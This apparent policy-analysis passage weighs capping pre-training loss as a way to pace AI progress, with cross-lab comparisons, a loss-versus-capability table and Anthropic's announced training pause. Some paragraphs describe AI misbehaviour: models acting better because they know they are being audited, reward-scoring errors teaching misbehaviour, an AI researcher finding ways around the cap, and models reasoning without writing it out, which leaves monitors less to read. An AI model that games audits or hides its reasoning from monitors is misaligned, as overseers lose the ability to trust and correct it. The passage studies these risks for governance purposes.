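Comparing loss across companies is difficult but possible. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's tokenizer cuts words into more pieces, which lowers its loss per token and would make its models look closer to a shared limit. Measuring loss per byte on a common text, as Magic did, would remove most of this difference.

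A bigger worry is that developers could game the metric. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a very capable model built never to produce the letter Z. The model would give every Z in the test text a probability of zero, so its loss would be infinite. Auditors would notice that, but a developer could also change the training objective or the way it ends a training run. Kaplan lists three drawbacks of using loss as a limit, one of which is that a company gives up almost nothing by making its loss worse. To lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to make its product worse or lie.

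His other two objections concern post-training. The first is that a limit on loss would have stopped the wrong models. 机器之心 gives these figures, with capability on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four.

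Kaplan also expects companies to respond by using smaller base models and much more reinforcement learning. Holmström and Milgrom's model supports him to the extent that pretraining and reinforcement learning compete for the same chips and researchers. A cap removes the reward for further pretraining, so those resources will go elsewhere. But the two stages also help each other, because reinforcement learning works better on a better base model. By Ord's estimate, matching the gain from doubling pretraining takes eight times as much reinforcement learning, and the leading companies probably already spend heavily on it. A cap would therefore very likely move effort into post-training but still slow progress, at least for a while.

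Larsen and colleagues are less sure about the slowdown. They find it plausible that today's base models are good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that does research better than people. Such an AI could then find ways around the cap. Companies would also keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them. If the limit ended or someone stole those methods, progress could catch up quickly. They support the proposal anyway, because a delay gives more time and developers could add other limits later.

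There is a separate dispute about whether more reinforcement learning would be dangerous. Kaplan argues that Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning tasks, and that a scoring mistake in even one can teach a model to misbehave. He also reports that larger base models ended up better aligned. In automated audits where a lower score is better, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67. This is weak evidence about a cap on reinforcement learning, since it compares models of different sizes, not models trained with different amounts of it. Kaplan concedes that Fable was also the model most aware of being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it was being audited.

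Pachocki has the opposite concern, that lower loss leaves monitors less to read, because OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve too. Anthropic wants to keep loss as an early warning and also track capability scores, attempts to evade monitoring and AI's contribution to research.

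### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. The loss its best model achieves may therefore stay flat for a time even if there is no technical ceiling, change in what customers want or shortage of chips.

Few outsiders would spot such a pause on a chart. Anthropic's lowest loss fell from 0.250 in April to 0.225 in November, or by about 0.005 every six weeks, and it releases new models at irregular intervals. The pause may also have little effect on capabilities, because smaller experiments continue. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December 2026 that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.
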